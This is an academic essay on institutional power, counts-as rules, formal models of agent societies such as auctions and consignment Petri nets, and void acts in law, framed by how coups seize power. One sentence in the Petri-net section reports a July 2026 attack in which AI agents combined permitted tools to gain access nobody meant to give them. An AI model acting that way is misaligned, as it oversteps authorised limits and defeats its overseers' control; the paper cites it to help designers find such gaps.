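# Void acts, de facto control and the seizure of institutional power

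## Institutional facts, powers and physical control

Institutional power is the capacity that an institution's rules give some people to change matters within it by performing a particular act. Judges, registrars, company directors, priests and people who chair meetings all have such powers. Lawyers and philosophers have long written about them, and in the 1990s computer scientists began to develop formal models of how software agents might act under rules. Coups and revolutions are difficult cases for all of them, because people who lacked the relevant power end up in charge.

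When the chairperson of a committee strikes the table with a wooden mallet, the meeting is over and nobody can put another motion. If a visitor from the public seats had struck the table just as hard with the same mallet ten minutes earlier, heads would have turned and the table might have been dented, but the meeting would have carried on. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt use the mallet example in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, a paper on rule-governed groups of software agents. They observe that a blow from someone without the power to close the meeting does not change its status, though it may have other effects.

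Both blows are brute facts, which hold whatever anyone accepts. The end of the meeting is an institutional fact, which holds only under an institution's rules, in this case the committee's. The American philosopher John Searle made the distinction well known. *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003) discusses an example in which the existence of the planet Earth is a brute fact and the existence of Utah is an institutional one. *Status functions and institutional facts* (Searle, 2015) contrasts a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a twenty-dollar bill, which buys things only because people collectively accept it as money.

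*What Is an Institution?* (Searle, 2007) defines an institution as a collectively accepted system of rules that enable people to create institutional facts. These rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C", which the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot wrote as "A counts as B in context C". For example, raising a hand at an auction counts as making a bid, and in some university departments a secretary's signature counts as the professor's.

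Whether an act A counts as B depends largely on the context C. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms for software agents, gives the example of walking out of a shop with goods without paying, which counts as stealing unless the person is the manager. In the committee room, A is a blow of the mallet, B is the closing of the meeting, and C includes the condition that the person holding the mallet is chairing the meeting. The visitor strikes the mallet but is not chairing the meeting, so the meeting does not close.

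The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divided the conditions more finely. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, by Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, reports his view that legal rules creating a power generally settle who qualifies to hold it, the manner and form in which the holder must exercise it, and the subject-matter it covers. Even a chairperson can therefore fail to exercise the power. Nodding when the rules require the mallet is the wrong form, and banging the mallet to declare, without a vote, that next year's budget is adopted falls outside the subject-matter.

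Searle calls counts-as rules constitutive, and distinguishes them from regulative rules such as "drive on the right", which govern something that people could do anyway. The philosopher Francesco Guala, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* summarises, thinks the difference is less fundamental. He holds that a constitutive rule is a naming device, so that "money" or "property" is short for a set of ordinary instructions that people have reasons to follow. Suppose the instructions are to use a piece of land if you occupied it first and to leave it alone if you did not. Searle argues that these do not add up to ownership, because an owner has a right to the land and is not under orders to do anything with it. This seems a good reply to that pair of instructions but a weaker one to Guala's general position, since one could add instructions for what everybody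 else must do when the owner agrees or refuses. The dispute matters little to the mallet case, because even if "the meeting is over" is only shorthand for "put no more motions", it is still the chairperson's blow that brings that instruction into effect.

An objection from the philosopher Barry Smith matters more once institutions keep their records on computers. Searle had treated the blips on a bank's disk as the physical thing that people count as money. Smith replied, in his exchange with Searle, that a blip only represents money. If Smith is right, altering the record and altering the fact are separate acts. An intruder who adds three zeros to a balance in the bank's database changes what the screen shows, but may not make the account holder any richer, and the bank will deny that the money is owed.

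### Ability, permission and power

The visitor had the ability to strike the table but not the institutional power to close the meeting. Ability is what an agent can in fact bring about, whatever the rules. Ability and power both differ from permission, which an agent has when no rule prohibits the act. The English word "can" is used for all three, but an agent may have any one of them without the other two.

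Sileno and colleagues use smoking as an example of permission without power. If a host lets guests smoke on the balcony, the guests need no power to do so, because lighting a cigarette changes no institutional fact. Permission also differs from ability, since a guest who is allowed to smoke may not have a lighter.

Theft shows that a person can have the ability to do something without the legal power to do it. Theft presupposes the institution of ownership, yet according to *Legal Power*, no person has the legal power to steal. A thief who rides away on a bicycle does not become its owner. His act does create an institutional fact, namely that he has committed a crime, just as leaving without paying counts as stealing in the shop example. Counts-as rules therefore cover more than powers. A power is a capacity that its holder can use to bring about the result the rules attach to it, whereas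 a thief becomes guilty whether he wants to or not. Similarly, a usurper's proclamation may make him a traitor without making him president.

The standard example of power without permission is the priest who has left the priesthood. Sileno and colleagues take it from canon law, the law of the Catholic Church, and the Vatican's published text of the code supports it. Under canon 290, a valid ordination never becomes invalid, but under canon 292, a man who loses the clerical state may no longer exercise the power that ordination gave him. Canon 900 of the same text makes a similar distinction. Any validly ordained priest can celebrate the Eucharist, but only one whom canon law does not impede celebrates it lawfully. A dismissed priest who says Mass therefore breaks Church law, but the Mass is still valid.

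Sileno and colleagues write that laicised priests retain "the sacramental powers", which is slightly too broad. To absolve sins, a priest ordinarily needs a further authorisation, called a faculty, which he can lose along with his office. The exception is a penitent in danger of death, whom any priest can absolve "validly and licitly" without a faculty under canon 976 of the *Code of Canon Law*. Canon 292 expressly preserves this exception. A laicised priest may therefore have the power to celebrate the Eucharist but be forbidden to use it, lack the power he once had to absolve in ordinary confession, and have both the power and the permission to absolve someone in danger of death.

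A person can also keep a power after losing the ability to exercise it. A chairperson on a stranded train, for example, still has the power to close the meeting but cannot reach the mallet.

### Why designers of agent societies needed the distinctions

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that act independently in a shared environment. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes normative multi-agent systems as the meeting point of multi-agent systems and normative systems, which are systems of rules about what agents ought to do and may do. A tutorial by Boella, Grossi and van der Torre repeats a fuller definition from 2005, in which agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and the system specifies how, and how far, agents can modify them.

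Designers wanted this because they could not rely on the agents to behave correctly. Artikis and colleagues have in mind electronic markets, negotiations and dispute resolution, where different parties supply the agents. The people running such a system don't know how the agents work internally, the agents may not share a goal, and nobody can predict what they will do. A specification that described only correct behaviour would not cover what happens when an agent misbehaves.

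Artikis and colleagues specified the rules of a society on four levels, which can be illustrated by an agent that bids out of turn in an online auction. The first level is physical capability, which determines whether the agent could send the message. The second is institutional power, which determines whether the bid raised the current price. Artikis and colleagues call a bid valid only if the bidder had the power to make it at that moment. The third level covers permissions, prohibitions and obligations, and the agent may have done something forbidden whether or not the price moved. The fourth covers sanctions. For instance, an auction house might strip an agent that bids out of turn of its power to enter other auctions.

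Distinguishing physical ability, institutional power and permission gives a designer three ways to deal with out-of-turn bids. She can block the message, so that the agent is unable to send it. She can redefine a valid bid, so that the message arrives but has no institutional effect. Or she can let the bid take effect and punish the bidder afterwards. Artikis and colleagues insist that there is no fixed relation between power and permission, and that it is sometimes valuable to forbid an agent to do what it has the power to do.

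Sileno and colleagues point out that computer systems generally treat permission and power as the same thing. If a database administrator grants a user the privilege of deleting records, the user can delete them; without the grant, the attempt fails. This is good enough for a file server, but it fails in digital markets, where a fraudulent scheme may consist of transactions that the infrastructure allows individually, and part of the scheme may take place outside the system. The infrastructure then enables a prohibited outcome, and people mostly recognise the fraud afterwards.

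Some newer tools do keep the notions apart, such as eFLINT, a language for writing norms that a computer can apply. Its designers explicitly aimed to support both power and permission, and they warn in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) that a missing permission does not necessarily mean a missing power. But eFLINT is not typical. According to *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026), the computational frameworks under active development still centre on duties and permissions and give too little attention to power.

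### Validity, control and legitimacy

Describing power in a state requires terms from law and political philosophy in addition to ability, permission and power. An act or a rule is legally valid when someone with the power to make it has made it in the way the legal order prescribes, so even a cruel statute can be valid. De facto control is control that someone exercises in fact, with or without a right to it. Moral legitimacy is a moral right to rule, which neither correct procedure nor effective control establishes by itself. The word "moral" is needed because the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen used "legitimacy" for a purely legal principle.

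The history of American land shows the difference between de facto control, legal validity and moral right. Before there was federal law on the matter, Searle remarks in his reply to Guala and Frank Hindriks, white settlers simply stole property from Native Americans. Those settlers had de facto control of the land but no title under federal law. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a person who lived on a quarter section of land, built a house there and farmed it for five years became its owner, with a legally valid title. The validity of that title does not settle whether the United States had any moral right to give the land away.

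Obedience does not settle the moral question either, because people can obey for different reasons that can look alike from the outside. According to the article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subordinates obey a superior because they believe that the person has a moral right to their obedience or because they fear what will happen if they refuse.

In the account of legal validity that *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* draws on, a power comes from the exercise of another power. The chairperson can close the meeting because the members elected her. They could elect her because the standing orders gave them a vote, and the standing orders bind the committee because a council with the power to do so adopted them. Kelsen addressed the puzzle of where this series begins with a "basic norm" that lawyers have to presuppose. This dependence on earlier powers makes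 it hard to take over an institution from below. The visitor would have to do something that counted as appointing himself, and he has no power to do that.

Someone who lacks the power to close a committee meeting can still lock the doors, take the mallet and minute book, and frighten the secretary into writing what he dictates. He then has de facto control of the room, but under the committee's rules the meeting is still not closed. Similarly, when army officers arrest a cabinet and read out a proclamation on the radio, the arrests and the broadcast are brute facts, and no rule of the existing constitution makes them count as a change of government. Yet some coups succeed, and a few years later judges apply the officers' decrees as law. If an act done without the required institutional power has no institutional effect, how does anyone seize power?

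## How formal models treat an act by someone without the power

Logicians and computer scientists have modelled, with different results, what follows under an institution's rules when somebody strikes the mallet without the power to close the meeting. In the logic that Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published in 1996, nothing follows about the meeting. In the framework of Artikis and colleagues, the blow is invalid by definition and the meeting stays open. Under the model in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, no power would cover the blow, and it would be undecided whether the meeting has closed.

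### The counts-as conditional

Jones and Sergot's *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* was the first attempt to set out the logic of counts-as rules. Jones returned to the subject with the logician Davide Grossi in a chapter of the 2013 *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*. Jones and Sergot write A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution s". They need the subscript because a raised hand counts as a bid at an auction and as a request to speak in a classroom.

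To express a power, they add a symbol for action. EₓA means that agent x sees to it that A. A registrar's power to marry people then takes this form:

EₓA ⇒ₛ EₛF

Here A is that the registrar has spoken the prescribed words, and F is that the couple are married. The formula means that the registrar's speaking these words counts in institution s as a means of guaranteeing that s sees to it that the couple are married. It treats the institution as an agent because the registrar only speaks the words, and the marriage comes from the rules. On this analysis, having a power means being the x in such a conditional. A wedding guest who speaks the same words performs the same physical act, but s contains no such conditional for guests.

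Jones and Sergot also give rules for deriving "counts as" conditionals from others. They allow replacing either side of a conditional with a logically equivalent statement. If A counts as B and A counts as C, then A counts as "B and C". If A counts as C and B counts as C, then "A or B" counts as C. If A counts as B and B counts as C, then A counts as C. This last rule, transitivity, has been more controversial than the others.

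Together these principles reproduce a feature of legal drafting that the legal philosopher Alf Ross described in 1957. Suppose a committee has three ways of closing a meeting, and closing it has four consequences, such as a ban on further motions and the start of a period for appeals. Linking each way of closing directly to each consequence would take twelve rules. With "the meeting is closed" as a middle term, seven are enough, three leading to it and four leading from it. In general, as Grossi and Jones note in Gabbay and colleagues, n ways and m consequences take n × m rules without the middle term and n + m with it. All four consequences depend on the middle term, so the visitor who lacks the power to close the meeting brings about none of them.

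Jones and Sergot reject two inferences for counts-as that ordinary logic allows. The first weakens a conclusion from "B" to "B or C". If counts-as allowed this, the registrar's words would count as guaranteeing that either the couple are married or Nixon is impeached, which Jones and Sergot call bizarre. The second strengthens a premise, so that if A is enough for B, then A together with anything else is also enough for B. They reject this second inference for a reason that bears directly on people who lack power.

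Suppose that y has no power to marry anyone but gets a registrar to perform the ceremony, perhaps with a threat. The registrar speaks the words and the couple are married. If y saw to it that the registrar spoke the words, then the registrar spoke them, so the statement about y's act implies the statement about the registrar's. If the logic allowed a premise to be strengthened, meaning replaced by a statement that implies it, y's act would also count as marrying the couple, and y would have acquired the registrar's power by getting him to use it. Jones and Sergot reject this conclusion. "Institutional power is not transferable in that way," they write, in a passage that Grossi and Jones reproduce.

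Someone without a power can obtain its result by controlling a person who has it. If an officer makes a president sign a decree at gunpoint, the officer still has no power to issue decrees, but the decree has the president's signature, as the rule for issuing decrees requires. The decree is valid unless the rule also requires him to sign freely.

### What the logic says about the visitor

Jones and Sergot use a second symbol for what holds according to an institution. DₛA means, roughly, that A is the case as far as s is concerned. Two principles connect it to the conditional:

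- If A ⇒ₛ B, then Dₛ(A → B).
- If A ⇒ₛ B, then A → DₛA.

Under the first principle, every counts-as rule of s is also a constraint that holds in s. Under the second, when the condition of a counts-as rule of s is met, it also holds in s that the condition has been met.

Let A be "the chairperson strikes the table" and B be "the meeting is closed", with A ⇒ₛ B as one of the committee's rules. The first principle gives Dₛ(A → B). When the chairperson strikes the table, A is true, and the second principle gives DₛA. Whatever follows logically from things that hold in s also holds in s, so DₛB is true, which means the meeting is closed as far as the committee is concerned. The conclusion is DₛB rather than B because a meeting can only be closed under somebody's rules.

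Let V be "the visitor strikes the table". The committee has no rule V ⇒ₛ B, so neither principle applies and nobody can derive DₛB, but nobody can derive that the meeting is still open either. *Revisiting constitutive rules* (Sileno 2015) quotes Jones and Sergot's description of counts-as as a "sufficient condition" for the institution to create a state of affairs, and the absence of one sufficient condition does not exclude another. For example, the meeting might close because its allotted time runs out just as the visitor strikes. The logic therefore does not state that the visitor's act failed.

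The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, whom Grossi and Jones quote, makes the same point in legal terms. Someone who does not comply with a constitutive rule commits no offence and faces no punishment; the result is "nullity". A separate rule may still prohibit the act.

Each D is indexed to an institution, so different institutions can disagree without contradiction. The axioms prevent a meeting from being both closed and not closed according to s, but it can be closed according to s and open according to another body t. Similarly, a deposed president can still hold office under the constitution while the officers who arrested him hold it under their own proclamation. The logic provides no way to express which of the two institutions matters.

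Grossi and several co-authors later developed a family of logics in which a rule produces its result only where its institution's rules apply. For example, a real registrar might play a registrar in a film and speak the correct words to two actors. In Jones and Sergot's logic, the marriage follows according to s once the rule's condition is met, so the drafter would have to specify in the condition that the ceremony is real. In the later logics, the scene falls outside the context that the rules define, so nothing follows from the words. An act can therefore fail because the situation is of the wrong kind, even when the person has the power.

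### Attempts and proclamations

The visitor did try to close the meeting, if that is what he meant by his blow. *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, by Governatori and Rotolo, can express this because it has separate symbols for attempting and succeeding. EᵢA means that agent i brings about A, so A must be true. HᵢA means that i attempts to bring about A, which may or may not be true. Every successful action is also an attempt. Raising a hand at an auction is an attempt to bid, and the auction's counts-as rules determine whether it succeeds.

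These formal models treat an agent's proclamation that A as an attempt to achieve A. The attempt succeeds in an institution if a counts-as rule there makes the proclamation effective. When army officers announce on the radio that they are the government, they make an attempt for which the existing constitution has no such rule. Similarly, an agent's declaration on behalf of a company binds the company only if some rule makes it count as the company's declaration. Without such a rule, the declaration is a failed attempt, even if it looks official.

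Governatori and Rotolo also allow counts-as rules to have exceptions. Raising a hand counts as bidding, but not, they suggest, if the person also scratches his own head. Their system can state the general rule, add a contrary rule, and rank the second above the first. A drafter who foresees that a president might sign at gunpoint can therefore leave the original rule alone and add a stronger one that defeats it in that case. In Jones and Sergot's logic she would also have to foresee the case, but she would deal with it by adding "freely" to the condition of the original rule.

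### Valid and invalid acts

In the four-level specification by Artikis and colleagues, an action is valid at a point in time if and only if the agent who performed it had the institutional power to do so at that time. Lack of power is therefore enough to make the action invalid, which would not follow if power were merely a sufficient condition for validity. Power gained later does not validate an earlier action, so a bidder who registers at noon does not make her 11:55 bid valid.

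They also use "Agent x made a bid" to mean only that x signalled an intention to bid, and "Agent x made a valid bid" to mean that the price changed as well. They have some reservations about this vocabulary, and warn that words such as "valid", "improper" and "void" have specific meanings in some settings that vary from one to another, so a lawyer's "void" may not mean the same as their "invalid".

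To run such a specification on a computer, researchers describe the society as a series of states. Each state lists the facts, including who has which powers, what each agent may do, and whom the society has sanctioned. An event moves the society from one state to the next. Most facts stay the same unless a rule changes them, which computer scientists call inertia. Given a starting state and a list of events, the program works out the current state. The committee's meeting stays open because of inertia. The visitor's blow goes on the list of events, but no rule makes it close the meeting.

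In an invented auction, Ana has registered as a bidder and Ben has not. A person has the power to bid an amount if she has registered, the sale is open and the amount is higher than the current price. A valid bid makes that amount the current price and puts the bidder in the lead. The auction house forbids unregistered people to bid and bars anyone who does from its later sales.

| Step | Event | Valid? | Price | In the lead | Ben barred from later sales? |
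|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auctioneer opens the sale | Yes | 100 | Nobody | No |
| 1 | Ana bids 120 | Yes | 120 | Ana | No |
| 2 | Ben bids 150 | No | 120 | Ana | Yes |
| 3 | Ana bids 160 | Yes | 160 | Ana | Yes |
| 4 | The auctioneer strikes the hammer | Yes | 160 | Ana buys | Yes |

At step 2, Ben's bid is invalid, so the price stays at 120 and Ana stays in the lead. But his bid still changes the state, because it breaks a prohibition that the house has backed with a sanction.

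At step 3, Ana raises her own bid because she cannot see the register, heard somebody call out 150, and believes she is losing. Her bid of 160 is valid, and she pays 40 more than the price at which she was already winning. No rule connects Ben's bid with the price, but his bid affects the price through Ana's belief and her power to make a valid bid, which Ben lacks.

Artikis and colleagues allow for effects of this kind when they remark that the unauthorised mallet blow "may have other effects". Under their definition, Ben's bid does not itself change the price, but the definition does not determine how the other people in the room will respond, and they may respond with acts that have full institutional effect. An institution can therefore consistently treat an act as void and still end up in a state it would not have reached without that act.

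If the house had physically blocked Ben's bid, Ana would have heard nothing and would probably have paid 120. Declaring his bid invalid does not have the same effect, because she still hears it. Artikis and colleagues expect that there will usually be very few opportunities to make forbidden acts impossible, so they also provide for sanctions.

Invalidity does not undo an effect that has already occurred. In his chapter of Gabbay and colleagues, Sergot describes a car park from which one administrator is banned. He remarks that one can easily imagine rules that permit the gatekeeper to stop the administrator's car from coming in but not to remove it once it is there. Either act leaves the car outside, so a logic that represents only results cannot distinguish them, and Sergot has to add symbols for the states before and after the act. Calling the parking void would not move the car. Someone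 would need the ability to tow it and, under the rules Sergot imagines, a permission that the gatekeeper doesn't have.

### When a brute fact is enough

Whether someone can seize a power depends largely on how the designer words the condition for having it. Suppose that Ben gets hold of the register and writes his own name in it. If the house gives the power to bid to people "whom the clerk has registered", his entry has no effect, because he is not the clerk. If it gives the power to people "whose name appears in the register", he now has the power to bid. His bids are valid and raise the price, even if the house punishes him for tampering with the register.

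Jones and Sergot's conditional can make a power depend on someone else's valid act or on a brute fact, since its left-hand side can be any act or state of affairs. If a committee resolves that whoever is holding the mallet has the power to close the meeting, anyone strong enough to take the mallet gains that power. The principle that an unempowered act has no institutional effect therefore protects an institution only as far as its rules make powers depend on other people's valid acts. Where the rules make a power depend on a brute fact, anyone who controls that fact can gain the power under the rules. Software often works this way, since a program that checks for the correct password does not normally check how the user obtained it.

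Ben can do nothing more in this model, because Artikis and colleagues assume that the rules stay fixed while the society runs and that there is only one institution. Their specification doesn't cover an agent who sets out to replace the rules.

### Abilities and powers that come apart

An agent's institutional power can also stop matching their physical ability when nobody has broken a rule. To study this, Andrea Marino and three colleagues at the University of Amsterdam use diagrams to model what agents can physically do as a separate process alongside the institution's rules. Two of the four had already used this kind of diagram for constitutive rules. Sileno, Boer and van Engers argued that neither logical conditionals nor statements of cause and effect can completely capture the structure of such rules.

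The diagram is called a Petri net. It contains places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which stand for actions. An action takes tokens out of some places and puts tokens into others, and it is possible, or "enabled", only while the places it draws on hold enough tokens. When a shop sells its last lamp, for example, the sale uses up the token in the place for lamps, so the shop cannot sell another. The distribution of tokens at a given moment is called a marking.

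*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* defines an agent as able to perform an action at a marking if the net assigns the action to that agent and the marking enables it. An enabled action may never happen. Powers and duties are kept outside the net in a list called the institutional state, with entries of the form "this agent has the power to do this" or "this agent has the duty to do this". When actions take place, a set of rules called the policy adds and removes entries.

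The worked example is a simplified version of a dispute over a collection of Star Wars Lego. An owner hands goods to a broker to sell for her. At the start, the owner has the power to instruct the broker and to end the arrangement, the broker has a contractual power to sell the goods, and a creditor of the broker has the power to put him into bankruptcy. In the example, the creditor can seize the goods if the broker becomes insolvent, but this is an assumption and not a statement of the real law.

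| Action | Who can do it | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Owner | Broker's duty to sell | Owner's power to instruct |
| Sell | Broker | Nothing | Broker's duty to sell |
| Terminate | Owner | Nothing | Broker's power to sell, owner's power to terminate |
| Bankrupt | Creditor | Creditor's power to seize | Broker's power to sell, creditor's power to bankrupt |
| Seize | Creditor | Nothing | Creditor's power to seize |

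Before the owner instructs him, the broker has the power to sell but not the ability, because selling requires a token that only her instruction produces. The model does not treat this as a defect, since she may still instruct him. A power is ungrounded only if its holder cannot use it now and will not become able to at any later stage of the process.

Once the broker sells the goods, he can never sell them again, but the policy has not removed his power to sell. That power stays on the list until the owner terminates the arrangement or the creditor bankrupts him.

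The opposite mismatch arises if the creditor bankrupts the broker after the owner has instructed him but before he has sold. The broker loses his power to sell, but he can still sell because the goods are still in his shop and the owner's instruction has not been undone. This is an illegitimate ability, meaning that an agent can do something now but holds no power that covers the action.

If the creditor then seizes the goods, the broker still has a duty to sell goods he no longer has. In the model, this is an ungrounded duty.

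In the bankruptcy case, the owner, the broker and the creditor have each done only what they had the power to do. The illegitimate ability comes from the order in which they acted, and it exists before the broker has done anything wrong. Marino and colleagues therefore want designers to search for such cases in advance. They mention the July 2026 attack on the Hugging Face platform, which involved OpenAI's agents, as a reminder that agents permitted to use certain tools can combine the tools' effects to gain access that nobody meant to give them.

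The definition of illegitimate ability covers every action in the net for which the agent has no power, even actions unrelated to the institution. If the net included lighting a cigarette, the guest on the balcony would have an illegitimate ability, although smoking requires no power. The definition works in the consignment example because all the actions there, such as selling and seizing, change institutional facts. Applying it to a larger process requires leaving actions like smoking out of the net. "Legitimate" is a formal term here and does not mean that anyone has a moral right to act.

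### Why a rule cannot take away an ability

The central result in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* is a lemma that the policy never changes what agents are able to do. To prove it, the paper shows that every history of the whole system, with its powers and duties, contains a sequence of actions that the bare Petri net allows, and that any sequence the net allows can take place in the whole system. The second claim holds because the policy only updates the list of powers and duties after each action and cannot stop one. The same markings are therefore reachable under every policy. Ability depends only on the marking and on which agent the net assigns to which action, so the abilities are the same too.

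The lemma follows almost directly from how the model is built, since a policy that can only edit a list will not stop a sale. A database does stop a user who has lost the privilege of deleting records, but the model would represent that loss as a change to the net, because the software that refuses the request is part of the machinery and not the list. The lemma is useful because the designer must say whether she has changed the list or the net. For example, a memo announcing that a former employee no longer has the power to sign for the company changes the list, while taking back his keys and passwords changes the net.

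The repair theorem builds on this. Both kinds of mismatch violate an "if … then" requirement. An agent that is able to do something should have a power that covers it, and an agent that has a power should have some way, now or later, to use it. One can repair either violation by removing the "if" part or supplying the "then" part. An illegitimate ability is an ability in the net with no matching power on the list, so one can remove the ability by changing the net or supply the power by changing the list. An ungrounded power is a power on the list that the net gives no way to use, so one can remove the power by changing the list or supply a way to use it by changing the net.

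The paper accepts only repairs that remove something, unless there is an independent reason to add. A designer therefore has to remove an illegitimate ability operationally, by changing what agents can do, and an ungrounded power institutionally, by taking it off the list. Without this restriction, a designer could cure every illegitimate ability by granting the agent the missing power, so that the bankrupt broker's ability to sell became a right to sell. Marino and colleagues object that this may accommodate a defect in the design instead of correcting it. Granting the power to govern to officers who already control the capital would be the same type of repair, and would need an independent reason.

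They repaired the consignment example by hand. On the institutional side, a sale now ends the broker's power to sell. On the operational side, the broker needs a token representing his mandate in order to sell. Bankruptcy now uses up that token, and the owner's instruction cannot restore it. Selling and terminating also use it up. Each of these three actions removes the original powers and the duty to sell, though bankruptcy still gives the creditor the power to seize. After these changes, powers and abilities match in every state the process can reach. They also required that the goods could still end up sold, returned to the owner's control by termination, or seized. Without a requirement like this, the easiest repair would be to delete the process, since an empty net contains no mismatches. They have not yet worked out a general method for finding repairs, and one stylised example cannot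 show how well the approach would work on a real organisation.

The lemma also covers only what can happen, not how likely it is. This matters little for a box of Lego, which the broker can hand over whatever the court has decided, but it matters a great deal when an ability depends on other people's obedience. When a government dismisses a general, his soldiers are still able to carry out his next order, so in the model his ability to move them is unchanged. Whether they will carry it out may depend entirely on whether they accept his dismissal. Marino and colleagues suggest that a version of the net with probabilities could estimate how likely an action is, but they have not built one.

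The bankrupt broker can still sell the goods, although he lacks the power to do so. In the auction, Ben's invalid bid left the price unchanged. In the consignment model, however, the policy responds to the action whether or not the agent had the power, so if the broker sells, his duty to sell disappears just as it would after an authorised sale. The list of powers serves only to classify his act as illegitimate, and the paper states that the model does not determine whether an unempowered act produces its intended institutional effect. The example also uses the single name "sell" for both handing over the goods in exchange for money and transferring ownership, although the two are formally separate. The model therefore leaves open whether a buyer who has paid for the Lego and received it also owns it.

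## Void, voidable and de facto acts in law

A void act never has its intended legal effect, because the person who performed it lacked the power to perform it, whereas a voidable act has that effect until a competent body annuls it. In English law, for example, a marriage between a brother and sister is void, so the two are never married. A marriage that one spouse refuses to consummate is voidable, so the couple are married until a court annuls it.

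A voidable act does not fit the two values, valid and invalid, that Artikis and colleagues allow, because it is valid now but a court may later decide that it was invalid. Courts have also upheld, for some purposes but not others, acts by people who had no legal power to perform them.

The difference between void and voidable matters most to people who receive orders. Suppose a town official orders a woman to demolish her garage, but only a different official has that power. If the order is voidable, she must obey it or get it annulled. If it is void, she can ignore it, but she risks a later ruling that it was not void.

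### Who decides that an act is void

Kelsen wrote in *The Dynamic Aspect of Law* that only a competent authority can create valid norms, so a command is not valid merely because somebody issues it. On that view the garage order is invalid. But in a 1929 essay, translated into English as *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication*, he argued that the woman cannot safely rely on its invalidity.

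Kelsen calls an act null if it is presented as a legal act but does not meet the conditions a higher norm sets. Nobody needs to annul such an act, and anyone may examine it, find the defect and ignore it. Without further rules, every defective act would be null and all citizens would judge for themselves. In practice, legal orders reserve the question to particular bodies, especially when the act comes from a public authority. People then have to treat the act as binding until that authority or another one annuls it.

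A legal order could still lay down minimum conditions and treat any act that fails them as null. Kelsen's example is a constitution under which whatever the official gazette publishes as a statute counts as a statute until the competent body annuls it. But people may disagree about whether a text met the conditions. If everyone could decide that alone, anyone could escape any statute by claiming that it failed the conditions, so an authority has to decide this question too.

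The woman can refuse to demolish her garage, but she does so at her own risk. If the judges find that the order met the minimum conditions, they will hold her responsible for disobeying it, even if another body might annul it later. If they agree with her, Kelsen regards their decision as an annulment that takes effect from the day of the order. He concludes that, for the authority that decides, nullity is only a limiting case of annullability.

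Kelsen makes an exception for an act by someone who is in no way a public authority, because a procedure to annul it would be pointless. The visitor who strikes the committee's table clearly falls under this exception. But he admits that legal theory has no general formula for distinguishing something that only looks like a statute from a defective statute that is valid for the time being. Officers who issue decrees from the presidential palace are hard to place because the constitution gives them no authority, yet they have the official seal and command the people who enforce the law.

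Kelsen's argument shows that somebody must make the final decision on whether the garage order was void, but not that the order was valid until then. In a later essay, Kelsen separated the question of what a legal act is from the question of who decides whether a particular act is one, and his 1929 argument addresses only the second. An insurer may accept only its own doctor's diagnosis, but the patient's illness does not begin on the day of the diagnosis. Similarly, even if only a court's finding counts, that finding may be about something that was already true.

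Annulment also comes in degrees. A court may refuse to apply a general rule in one case but leave it in force for everyone else, as Kelsen says American courts do with statutes. Alternatively, a central court may remove the rule for all cases. The removal may take effect from the date of the decision, a later date or some point in the past. Kelsen considered it politically naïve to expect a parliament to annul its own statute because another body had found it unconstitutional.

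### Why nullity is not a punishment

Hart argues in *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that nullity is not a penalty for getting a legal procedure wrong. Someone who makes a will with too few witnesses has produced a "nullity", he writes, but has not disobeyed an order. Hart was responding to the view of the nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin that laws are orders backed by threats. A defender of that view could say that nullity is the threat behind the rules on making a will.

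Hart gives two reasons for refusing to call nullity a sanction. The first is that nullity may not harm the person who failed to meet the conditions for a valid act. A judge may not care whether his order is valid, and a defendant may be delighted to learn that he was too young for a contract to bind him. The second, to which Hart gives more weight, is that a rule can exist without a sanction but not without the nullity that follows from failing to meet its conditions. If nobody punished assault, a rule against it would still make sense as a standard of behaviour. If a will without witnesses were as valid as one with two, nothing would remain of the rule requiring witnesses. Hart compares this with scoring in a game, since a rule about goals would not exist if every kick counted as a goal.

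Nullity often hurts someone, such as the friend who expected to inherit, and legislators may count on this to make people careful. But the argument from imagining the sanction away does not depend on whether anyone suffers. It also fits a 1958 remark by Hart, quoted by Kanowitz (1966) in *The Place of Sanctions in Professor H.L.A. Hart's Concept of Law*. Hart found it plausible that a legal system must have sanctions for some of its rules, but not that every law must have one. Kelsen listed nullity with criminal and disciplinary liability as ways of protecting legality. This is compatible with Hart's view, because things that serve the same purpose can differ in kind.

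After a coup, whether the officers' acts are void is a separate question from whether the officers should be punished. Judges who convict them of treason have not thereby decided whether marriages made under their rule are valid.

### How a void act can have legal consequences

English judges have usually said that an unlawful administrative act is void, on the theory that an official who misuses a power has gone beyond it. Many acts by the right official are void in this sense, such as a decision taken without a fair hearing. But Lord Radcliffe observed in 1956 that an unlawful order "bears no brand of invalidity" on its forehead. It has the same effect as a lawful order unless somebody brings the right proceedings. In a 2001 seminar paper, *The legal effect of unlawful administrative acts*, Forsyth described such acts as "theoretically void yet functionally voidable".

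One traditional explanation is that courts presume an official act to be valid until someone successfully challenges it. Forsyth objects that courts could then convict people under rules that nobody had the power to make, and that citizens who cannot afford a lawsuit would have to accept whatever an official told them. The act would also need a source of legal power in the meantime, and no statute gives officials a general power to make unlawful decisions. Mahlangu's *Balancing Legality and Certainty* (2020) reports that South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal also rejected the presumption in the *Oudekraal* case of 2004.

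Forsyth's solution is to look at the powers of the next official to act, whom he calls the second actor. A void act still exists in fact, and the second actor may act on it. Whether the second act is valid depends on whether the second actor's powers require the first act to be valid or only to have taken place.

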